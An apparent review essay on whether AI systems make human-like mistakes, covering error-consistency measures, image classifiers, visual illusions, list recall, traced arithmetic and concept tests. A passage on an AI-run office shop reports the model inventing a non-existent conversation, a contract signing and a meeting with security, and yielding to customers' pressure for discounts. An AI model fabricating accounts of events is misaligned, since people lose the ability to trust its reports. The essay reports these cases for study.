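In the row with a κ of 0.35, the machine never makes a mistake that the person avoids. κ is low because the person's other 15 errors count as disagreements. A low κ can therefore mean that a machine makes strange mistakes, or that it makes only some of the mistakes people make. To judge whether a machine's mistakes will surprise people, it also helps to know what share of them fall on items that people get wrong, which in this case is all of them.

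A machine that makes no errors has a κ of 0 with every person, however accurate that person is. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, because κ can then be read as the share of results the machine copied, whatever its accuracy. Even on such items, the machine's accuracy limits how high κ can be. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time can't have copied more than a tenth of a person's results, because half of what it copied would be wrong.

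κ also varies a lot by chance. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that even 400 items left a 95 per cent confidence interval about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the best-known comparisons. They advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for an accuracy of about 75 per cent. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 image classifiers, its main conclusion held up: people agreed with one another more than the classifiers agreed with people. The ranking of the classifiers was much less secure, since no classifier's interval was separate from its neighbours'.

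### What κ can reveal about strategy

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They aren't sufficient because different mechanisms can produce the same errors, as with the two clocks. But calling them necessary seems too strong. That holds for errors the strategy produces, but not for slips, such as when a tired participant clicks on the wrong icon. If two people used the same strategy and made only slips, their κ would be close to 0. A machine's κ with people therefore means little until researchers know the κ between people. The κ between people serves as a practical ceiling, because it would be unreasonable to expect a machine to resemble people more than they resemble each other.

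### Whether the wrong answers match

Because κ is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, it counts two different wrong answers, such as "Sydney" and "Vienna", as agreement. *Misclassification agreement* measures how often two parties give the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong, corrected for chance. Suppose a person and a machine mislabel the same 15 pictures and choose the same wrong label for 9 of them, so their observed agreement is 0.6. If they would choose the same wrong label for a fifth of the pictures by chance, given how often each uses each label, misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

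The two measures can give different results. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that people shown very low-contrast pictures agreed strongly about which ones they could recognise, but seldom chose the same wrong label when they made mistakes. With other distortions, the picture often suggested a particular wrong answer, which the researchers call a "false lead", and several people chose it. A shared false lead is more specific than a shared failure, so it is better evidence of a shared process, for the same reason that a particular wrong answer in subtraction is. However, comparing wrong answers uses only the items that both parties got wrong, so if two accurate parties share 5 errors out of 100 items, the comparison is based on only those 5 items.

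### From simple networks to the models of 2025

Machines did poorly in the first tests of error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues compared the answers of ten people with those of sixteen image classifiers on the same pictures. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The classifiers were all *convolutional networks*, which scan a picture for small local patterns and combine these into larger ones.

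The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, even though the networks differed in design. The κ between networks and people was close to 0 on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. Another network had feedback connections and was considered the best available model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, but its errors looked much like those of an ordinary network without feedback.

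Those networks were also less accurate than people on the altered pictures, so their unusual errors might have come from a weakness that better models would not have. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test built for stronger models, gives some evidence about this. It uses photographs distorted in six ways that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with small stickers. Nineteen people looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to choose among 16 categories, which gave 11,400 answers in all.

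The best of 58 models averaged 67.5 per cent correct across the six distortions, while people averaged 47.0 per cent. Taking only the best person's score on each distortion raises the human average to 55.2 per cent. On the mosaics, the best person scored slightly higher than the best model, at 58.0 per cent against 53.6. On the pictures with stickers, the best model scored 53.4 per cent and the best person 35.7. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify the object from the background visible between the stickers.

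The models' error consistency with people had not risen with their accuracy. The paper's text gives a κ of 0 to 0.4, much as for older models on other pictures, but one of its charts shows 0.15 to 0.45. Only one person saw each picture, so we can't calculate how far two people would have agreed, or tell how much of the remaining gap between models and people is real. If two people would have reached a κ of only 0.5, a model at 0.4 would be fairly human-like.

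### Mild and severe distortion

Xu and colleagues had that missing figure because they used an existing collection in which several people had judged the same pictures. They compared 31 models with people on 14 types of distortion, including blur, visual noise and reduced contrast. They sorted the conditions by how much each lowered human accuracy, so a "mild" blur and a "mild" noise are about equally hard for people. Earlier comparisons often averaged over all strengths of a distortion or matched strengths by eye. Xu and colleagues left out the most extreme conditions, where people were only guessing, because guesses contain no human pattern for a machine to match.

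The most human-like type of model depended on how severely the pictures were distorted. Convolutional networks matched people better under mild distortion than *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into patches and learn how each patch relates to the others. The order reversed under severe distortion, and the convolutional networks' κ with people fell to nearly 0 on heavily blurred or noisy pictures. Models trained on pictures together with text did well in both conditions.

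Under some mild distortions, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, making many of the same mistakes as people. But when Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures over a range of conditions, no model came near the level of agreement between people. The study tested standard research systems, not the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026.

### Recent models on silhouettes

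In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues had used, and compared them with the same ten people. The models included eight from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and eight of Anthropic's Claude models. In 2020 the convolutional networks had averaged 54 per cent on silhouettes, well below people. In the 2026 study, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, who scored 71.9 per cent on these 80.

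The average κ between two people was 0.489, and four models reached or passed it: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy fell short, typically reaching about 78 per cent of the human figure. The table gives examples. CLIP and SigLIP are smaller systems that learned to match pictures with captions, and BEiT learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

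| | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 71.9% | 0.49 (average pair) |
| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |

Athreya and Malladi scored each model against the ten people as a group, and Claude Opus 4.6 got a κ of 0.59. When they scored each person against the other nine, the results ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so Opus 4.6 falls near the top of the human range.

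This is the best evidence so far that a machine can match the pattern of human errors on a visual task, and it means the gap Geirhos and colleagues found is not permanent in machine vision. But 80 pictures is far below the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the ranking of the models is uncertain and the top four may owe part of their position to luck. The people also saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, which may have caused some of their errors. The models had no such limit, so it isn't obvious why they should repeat those errors.

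Models that were human-like on silhouettes were not necessarily human-like on other tasks. In one task, Athreya and Malladi showed the models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. The only right answer is the one people tend to choose. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the usual human choice 56 per cent of the time, whereas people agree with it about 86 per cent of the time when researchers ask again. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, agreed with it 40 per cent of the time, only one percentage point more than a model could score by always naming the object in the same position.

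### Whether more accurate models are more human-like

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, accuracy and κ on the silhouettes had a positive rank correlation of 0.38 across the 45 models, so the more accurate models tended to be somewhat more human-like. These results don't show the fall in likeness with rising accuracy that the title suggests.

The weaker models account for most of this trend. In the paper's results, the 11 models that were less accurate than people have an average κ of 0.28, and the 34 that were more accurate average 0.40. The trend disappears among those 34, where the ten most accurate average 0.40 and the twelve least accurate average 0.42. A model that can barely recognise silhouettes fails on many that people find easy, so its errors can't closely match which silhouettes people find hard. Once a model has reached human accuracy, further gains are a poor guide to whether its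 remaining errors resemble people's.

Other vision results fit this account. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were no more consistent with people on line drawings. In the study by Xu and colleagues, vision transformers often beat convolutional networks on clear pictures but made less human-like errors under mild distortion. Li and colleagues go further and say that better performance now indicates less human-like vision, which is too strong as a general rule given the four models that combined high accuracy with a human level of consistency.

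When a machine becomes much more accurate than people, its likeness to them as measured by κ has to fall, because it makes too few errors to share theirs. Something similar happens with difficult sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on *garden-path* sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. A classic example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which the horse that fell is the one that somebody raced past the barn. People do worse on these sentences than on similar ones that aren't misleading. Models showed the same difference only if they were strong enough to understand the ordinary sentences but not strong enough to understand the garden-path ones equally well. OpenAI's o3 was too good at one type of garden-path sentence to resemble people.

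The same work also tested "depth-charge" sentences, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take this to mean that doctors should treat every head injury, although it literally says the opposite. Like people, all the OpenAI models had more trouble with these sentences than with the matching ordinary ones. This is a loose test of likeness because it measures only whether a model is less accurate on the depth-charge sentences. Two systems could both pass while failing on different sentences and misreading them in different ways.

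### Language models and human difficulty

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were right less often on items that people found harder, but could not be relied on even for the easiest items. More recent tests suggest that both findings still broadly hold, with some striking exceptions among the easiest and the hardest items.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compared models with people on Dutch word puzzles, using three human judgments for each puzzle. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for instance, solved 17.8 per cent of the puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8 per cent of those where all three were right. The relationship was patchy for some smaller models. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers examined these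 puzzles but found no single cause, and concluded that the model was simply better at producing possible answers and choosing among them.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite exception in puzzles that ask for words satisfying spelling rules. Over 80 per cent of people found "loll", but the models missed it 98.3 per cent of the time. "Data", "toon" and "papa" were also easy for people, and the models missed them more than 92 per cent of the time, although they clearly had these words in their vocabulary. All four words repeat a letter, which hints that the models have trouble keeping track of individual letters, possibly because they process text in chunks that often contain several.

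The overall correlation between human and machine difficulty therefore doesn't make human projection safe, because it describes the average item and allows many exceptions.

The models agreed with one another about which spelling puzzles were hard (average correlation 0.457) more than any of them agreed with people about which words were hard. The comparison is imperfect because scores for whole puzzles contain less random variation than scores for single words. But the result is consistent with the one from vision, where convolutional networks' errors resembled each other's more than they resembled human errors.

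### Whether the errors are spread evenly

Researchers can test Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI mistakes don't cluster by topic by sorting items into groups and comparing error rates. When Sugiura and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole quiz questions, it answered 95.0 per cent correctly, but its errors were not evenly spread. It missed 3.4 per cent of questions whose answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7 per cent of those whose answer had no entry. Human players' accuracy differed by only 1.4 percentage points between the same two groups.

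This is probably because Wikipedia is a prominent part of the text language models learn from, while few people have learned their general knowledge from an encyclopaedia. Answers that have their own Wikipedia articles are probably also more common in the rest of the training text. Questions with numerical answers formed another cluster. Many of these require a count, such as how many US states have a coastline, so a model has to combine many separate facts to answer them.

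The clusters can also differ between models. Answers in Latin letters, often acronyms, were GPT-4o's best category but the worst for Swallow, a model with extra training on Japanese text. A warning about one model's weak spots may therefore not apply to another. The comparison is limited because the players' skill level is unknown and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

A more recent test, *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), used harder questions but had no human participants. It gave 423 questions to five models that could search the web. All five failed on 244 of them, and exactly one model succeeded on 49. If the models had failed independently of one another, 244 shared failures would imply at least 140 questions with exactly one successful model, however accurate each model was. The actual figure is about a third of that, so the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

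However, errors that cluster on certain questions don't necessarily cluster by topic. The models failed most often on the questions in German and Indonesian. They might search less well in those languages, but those questions may also have been harder. Without giving the same questions to people, nobody can tell whether they were harder or whether people would have failed on the same ones as the models.

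## Testing whether the same mistake has the same cause

Comparing a person's answers with a machine's can show how often both fail on the same item, but not why. To find out why, a researcher can look for a new case where the possible causes would lead to different answers, as a teacher does to tell which of two subtraction bugs a student has.

If a language model names Sydney as Australia's capital because it treats a country's best-known city as the capital, it should make the same mistake about an invented country when told that one city there is far more famous than the others. If it is only repeating a common error about Australia, it should not, because there is no common error about the invented country to repeat. With a machine, investigators can also trace the internal steps that led to an answer, or disable some of them and see whether the mistake disappears.

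### Visual illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have fins at their ends. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. *Vision-language models*, which accept pictures as well as text, often give the same answer as people when asked which line looks longer. But many books and websites show the figure with an explanation, so a model could have learned the answer from them.

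The table shows what three possible causes predict when someone changes the picture and asks again which line looks longer.

| Possible cause | Fins swapped, lines equal | Fins removed, lines equal | Fins kept, one line much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges length as people do | The other line | Neither | The longer line |
| The model recognises a famous figure and recalls the usual answer | The same line as before | Perhaps the usual answer | The usual answer |
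| The model notices the fins and knows how people describe their effect | The other line | Neither | Depends on whether it checks the lengths |

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) used pictures like those in the last column. Ullman chose ten well-known illusions and made a look-alike of each that contains no illusion, such as Müller-Lyer lines of very different lengths, or an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit drawing. For nearly all ten illusions, he added a simpler picture to check that a model could answer the question at all. Of the eight models he tested, the three that recognised the real illusions best (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions.

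Ullman concludes that the models were probably matching each picture to similar ones from their training. He grants that a person who knows the illusions might also glance at a look-alike and say the lines are equal, but that person would see the difference on a closer look. Familiar pictures may not fully explain the mistakes, because the three models also reported illusions in some of the simple check pictures, which hardly resembled the famous ones. The questions may have been enough to prompt the usual answer, since "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is a stock question about a famous illusion.

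*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) asked models separately how things looked and how they really were. On fake illusions, where the things really are different, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tended to describe the appearance correctly but get the reality wrong, even when they had answered both questions correctly for the genuine version. We'd expect this from a model that has learned "they look different but are the same" and applies it to the fake illusions too.

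*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which suggests that models differ in how much they rely on memory. The researchers altered pictures of 27 illusions to reverse the correct answer, for instance by making two equal circles unequal. They also made matching pictures without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. To score a point, a model had to answer correctly both whether two things were the same and whether they were different.

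| Model | Classic illusion | Illusion with answer reversed | No illusion, original | No illusion, answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

All three models averaged about 48 per cent across the two illusion columns, but that average hides a large difference between the columns. GPT-5 almost always gave the textbook answer, even when the researchers had altered the illusion to make that answer false. Its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed at 0 to 5 per cent, however strong the alteration. Poor visual perception can't explain all of this, since GPT-5 did far better on the same kind of alteration without the illusion.

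Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 64 percentage points. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 could see the difference once it stopped relying on memory. But its accuracy on the original pictures fell by 84 points. If GPT-5 had started to compare the shapes accurately, it should have done well on both. It may have replaced its habitual answer, "the same", with "different". It may also have begun to misjudge the sizes as people do.

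Tests of newer models give stronger evidence that the picture itself affects their answers. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, redrew 25 illusions with new colours, sizes and layouts, and made versions with the misleading elements reversed or removed. He tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on them, with and without "thinking", a setting that lets a model work through a question before answering.

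When he asked which line was *actually* longer, or an equivalent question, the models seldom gave the illusion answer. The highest rate was 13 per cent, for Haiku without thinking, and Sonnet's was below 1 per cent. When he asked which *looked* longer, they gave the illusion answer again, and did so 71 to 89 per cent of the time even after he had told them the truth, much as an illusion persists for people who know about it.

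Some of these answers might have come from a preference for saying "top" or "left", so Watanabe also checked whether the models changed sides when he reversed the misleading elements. A model with a fixed preference would choose the same side as a person 50 per cent of the time. Among the answers that named a side after the model had heard the truth, Sonnet with thinking matched the human choice 85 per cent of the time overall and every time on the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without thinking scored only 55 per cent overall.

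Recognition still explained some of the results. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with notches facing inwards suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. The models reported a triangle at least 90 per cent of the time even when the notches faced outwards and people would see none. Three other figures gave similar results. The same model can therefore reach the human answer in different ways on different illusions.

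The third cause in the table is harder to rule out, because it would produce the same answers as human-like misjudgement when someone swaps or removes the fins. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that his data can't separate the two explanations. He also had no pictures that kept the fins but made one line actually longer, so it's unclear whether these models would fail Ullman's test.

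Researchers could also lengthen the line that looks shorter until the model labels the two equal. If the model misjudges length as people do, the extra length needed should vary with the size and angle of the fins as it does for people. A model that has only learned which line is supposed to look longer would not be expected to match people so closely.

Using unfamiliar pictures makes recall less likely, but it isn't enough to identify the cause of a mistake. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs that mislead people at first glance. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61 per cent of questions about them correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59 per cent. The photographs are clearly hard for the models too, but these scores don't show whether the models misread them in the same way people do.

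### Lists and long inputs

People who hear a list of words tend to remember the first and last ones best, which psychologists call the *serial-position effect*. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found a similar U-shaped curve in language models, which often did worst when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input. This is surprising because a person has to remember the list, whereas the model still has the whole input available when it answers.

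One explanation is that the curve is a by-product of how the models work and resembles the human one by coincidence. The models use *attention*, a calculation of how much each piece of text should influence another. In most language models, each piece can draw only on those before it, a restriction called *causal masking*, so the first pieces can influence everything that follows. Models also tend to give the first few pieces a lot of attention whatever they contain, which is called an *attention sink*. The way many models encode position favours nearby text, which helps the end of the input.

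*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025), which shares its main title with the earlier paper, argues that people and models show similar curves because they face similar demands. Some tasks need only recent information, so favouring the end works well. Others may need any part of the input, and research on human memory suggests that favouring the beginning is then an efficient strategy.

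To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few items recalled items near the end better. When trained on both tasks together, two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, produced the U-shaped curve.

They also tested whether the models' architecture explains the preference for the beginning of a list. A different kind of network that reads a list in order also favoured the beginning, but a model called T5, which can read the list in both directions, was about equally likely to start recalling from any position. When they disrupted the attention sinks, the preference for the beginning disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few items didn't change.

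The two explanations are therefore compatible, at least for these models. The task creates a demand, and the model's internal mechanisms affect how it meets that demand. People are partly similar, since a person hearing a list also takes in each word knowing only the earlier ones. But the experiments provide no evidence that human memory has anything like an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues also chose the tasks that produced the curve, so they showed that the demands of those tasks can cause it, but not that the demands of ordinary text caused it in the models of 2023.

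It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still show the curve. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weaker effect in larger models, and the newest model they trained, a small version of Llama 3.2, recalled the lists almost perfectly. But it still tended to start from one end of the list or the other. So a model can stop making a human-like mistake and still have the tendency that seems to cause it in weaker models.

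### Adding 36 and 59

Investigators can sometimes observe a model's method directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It could have learned that explanation from human writing without learning to add that way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, notes that models develop their own strategies during training because nobody programs them directly. Researchers therefore need to test the cause of a mistake rather than rely on the model's explanation.

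The answer was correct, but the two methods could produce the same wrong answer for different reasons. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. A model that gets the last digit right but estimates the sum too low could also answer 85. A sum that needs no carrying, such as 42 + 53, would distinguish these causes, because the forgetful pupil would get it right while a model with a poor estimate might still answer 85 or 105. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this prediction, but it follows from the method they found.

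That method is less alien than it may seem. Many people would add 60 to 36 and take away 1, and most adults know without calculating that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The tracing also relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, so the researchers checked their account by changing the model's internal activity and seeing how its answers changed. They studied a sum the model did without writing out its working, and a model that does write it out may really carry the 1.

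### Correct definitions and failed applications

If a person and a machine can get the same answer in different ways, passing an exam may not mean the same thing for both. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an exam, which can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

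The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake Potemkin villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

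Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how often models failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly. This "potemkin rate" was 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them, and 0.55 for judging whether something was an example. For the judging task, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time.

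The models also contradicted themselves. In a separate test, each one produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged what it had written. On an inconsistency scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini only 0.03. A consistent but mistaken idea of the concept could explain o3-mini's errors, but not contradictions like GPT-4o's.

The main weakness is that no group of people took the same tests. To address the worry that the tasks were too hard, the researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. That may be true of the rhymes, but it is less obvious for the psychology questions, where models had to spot biases in posts from an online forum and were marked against experts' judgments. Without human results, we don't know how often a person who can define "sunk cost fallacy" would fail to recognise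 one.

Definitions may also be poor keystones, since students can recite a definition without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify some examples correctly, and found that this only modestly improved their results on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. If its errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

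A test is valid for a machine if it catches the machine's misunderstandings, whether or not people share them. The paper's central claim, that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do, is therefore too strong. For example, a machine might think a haiku is any poem of exactly seventeen words. Few people would make that mistake, but an exam that required writing a haiku would probably expose it. The argument does show that someone has to check whether a human exam catches a model's misunderstandings, because an exam designed around human ones may miss others. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may no longer be current.

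### A language model runs a shop

Outside the laboratory, the same system can make both human-like and alien mistakes within days. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, emailed wholesalers and dealt with customers.

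Claudius made many errors that an inexperienced shopkeeper might make. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the first phase, describes how it passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Employees talked it into discounts. When one questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days.

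Claudius also made stranger errors, such as describing a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist and claiming to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. It told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent several emails to company security. It then noticed the date was 1 April, made up a meeting in which security had explained everything as a joke, and resumed normal operation. Anthropic admitted it didn't know why this had happened.

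The shopkeeping errors resemble a novice's but may have different causes. A novice might give discounts because they don't know what the goods cost. Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave them partly because its training had made it too inclined to help whoever was asking. Giving Claudius better information would solve the problem if ignorance of costs were the only cause, but customers should still be able to take advantage of it if this inclination also mattered.

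In the second phase, Anthropic gave the model better tools, including a system for keeping track of customers, because it thought poor tools had probably held the model back. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop became profitable but people could still manipulate the model. That suggests both causes mattered. But Anthropic also switched to more capable models, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

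### Characters learned from human writing

"I'll be wearing a navy blue blazer" is just what a human shopkeeper might say, but it isn't a mistake a human would make in that position, because human shopkeepers do have bodies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such behaviour by comparing a language model to an author. To predict human writing, the model has to learn to portray many characters, most of them human. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users mostly interact with. When the model portrays this character, it sometimes draws on human characters too literally and gives the assistant a body and clothes.

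On this view, human-like mistakes are to be expected. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, even says that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

Patterns inside the models provide evidence that the assistant reuses what the model learned from human text. Marks and colleagues describe research that found patterns for traits such as sarcasm and secrecy. These patterns are active when a model reads about people with those traits, and when researchers strengthen them artificially, the assistant shows the same traits. Other researchers found that a pattern distinguishing the assistant from other characters was already present before post-training. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from human text may be easier to find than those a model develops later, which would make the evidence look stronger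 than it is.

Their theory also has to explain mistakes that no human character would make. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the model as the character's author, just as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a brilliant chemist who thinks so too. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If human-like mistakes support the theory and alien ones are attributed to a lack of ability, few mistakes could count against it. Guest and Martin made the same complaint about research on neural networks. Marks and colleagues do say that answers serving some purpose other than portraying the character would be a problem for the theory, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

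If the theory is right, a model's cognition includes representations of human traits that affect what it does, and human psychology can help predict how the assistant will behave. But the model may not produce that behavior in the way the character would. An author can write a convincing panic attack while calm, and Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had done a sum by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. The theory makes imitation more likely, so it weakens human-like mistakes as evidence that models and humans share a process.

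According to Willison, the model's instructions in *Project Vend* began by telling it that it owned a vending machine. Most owners in human writing are people. Anthropic could test the theory by running the same shop many times, sometimes with instructions that describe the manager as a computer program without a body. If the theory is right, the model should promise to deliver in person less often under those instructions. If it still sold metal cubes at a loss, that mistake would probably have a different cause.

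## Changing which mistakes a system makes without changing how many

Schneier and Sanders proposed engineering language models to make more human-like mistakes. A developer trying this would want to change which mistakes a model makes without making it err more often. Researchers can do this easily with artificial advisers because they have an answer key and can choose which answers to make wrong. A working system has no answer key, so a change meant to alter its wrong answers may also make some of its right answers wrong.

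When judging a method, it helps to check whether the system's accuracy stayed the same and whether its internal processes changed. If a developer can change a system's error pattern without changing those processes, the pattern is a poor guide to the system's cognition.

### Choosing the least costly answer

An image classifier normally gives the label with the highest probability. Suppose for one picture it assigns 0.40 to "toaster", 0.35 to "tabby cat" and 0.25 to "Persian cat". It answers "toaster", even though the two cat labels have a combined probability of 0.60.

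A developer can instead assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and have the system choose the label with the lowest *expected penalty*. The system calculates this for each label by multiplying the penalty for each possible mistake by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the penalty is 1 for confusing the two cats and 5 for confusing a cat with a toaster.

| Answer | Calculation | Expected cost |
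|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 | 3.00 |
| Tabby cat | 0.40 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 | 2.25 |
| Persian cat | 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 | 2.35 |

The answer moves from "toaster" to "tabby cat", although the network and its probabilities are exactly as before.

The drawback becomes clear over many pictures. If the probabilities are accurate, then of 100 pictures like this one, about 40 will show toasters, 35 tabbies and 25 Persians.

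| The picture shows | Number | Old answer, "toaster" | New answer, "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 40 | Right | Wrong, cost 5 |
| Tabby cat | 35 | Wrong, cost 5 | Right |
| Persian cat | 25 | Wrong, cost 5 | Wrong, cost 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60 mistakes, cost 300 | 65 mistakes, cost 225 |

The Persians are the only group where the kind of mistake changes but the number doesn't, because a mild mistake replaces a severe one. The system loses 40 right answers on the toasters and gains 35 on the tabbies, so it makes five more mistakes overall. If the probabilities are accurate, a rule that uses nothing else loses accuracy whenever it picks a label other than the most probable one, unless the two are tied. The loss is the difference between their probabilities, which is small here (0.40 versus 0.35).

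The new rule does change part of the process that produces an answer, but only the final choice, which comes after the network has finished recognition. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell a sprain from a fracture may decide to treat such cases as fractures, and she will then make different mistakes with the same knowledge. Someone who saw only the classifier's answers might wrongly think it had learned more about cats.

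### Better mistakes, or only more of them

To test such methods on real pictures, researchers need a measure of how bad a mistake is. They usually arrange the labels in a tree, with tabbies and Persians under "cat", and "cat" and "dog" under a broader category. The *mistake severity* of a wrong answer is the height of the lowest category that contains both the wrong label and the right one.

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, compared well-known image classifiers from several years and found that the number of mistakes had fallen sharply while their average severity had hardly changed. They then trained networks to make milder mistakes. One method penalises a network more for getting a broad category wrong than for getting a fine distinction wrong. With this extra penalty set high, average severity on pictures of 608 kinds of things fell from 6.97 to 6.58,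 but the error rate rose from 31.6 to 37.2 per cent.

This method fails the accuracy check. It also increased the total harm, as average severity over all the pictures rose from 2.20 to 2.45 when correct answers were counted as zero.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the retrained networks made about as many severe mistakes as before but many more mild ones, which lowered the average severity. For example, if a system makes ten mistakes of severity 6 and then starts making ten more of severity 2, its average falls from 6 to 4 even though it still makes all the original mistakes. *Hier-COS* (2025), which proposes a newer training method, also advises comparing severity scores only alongside accuracy.

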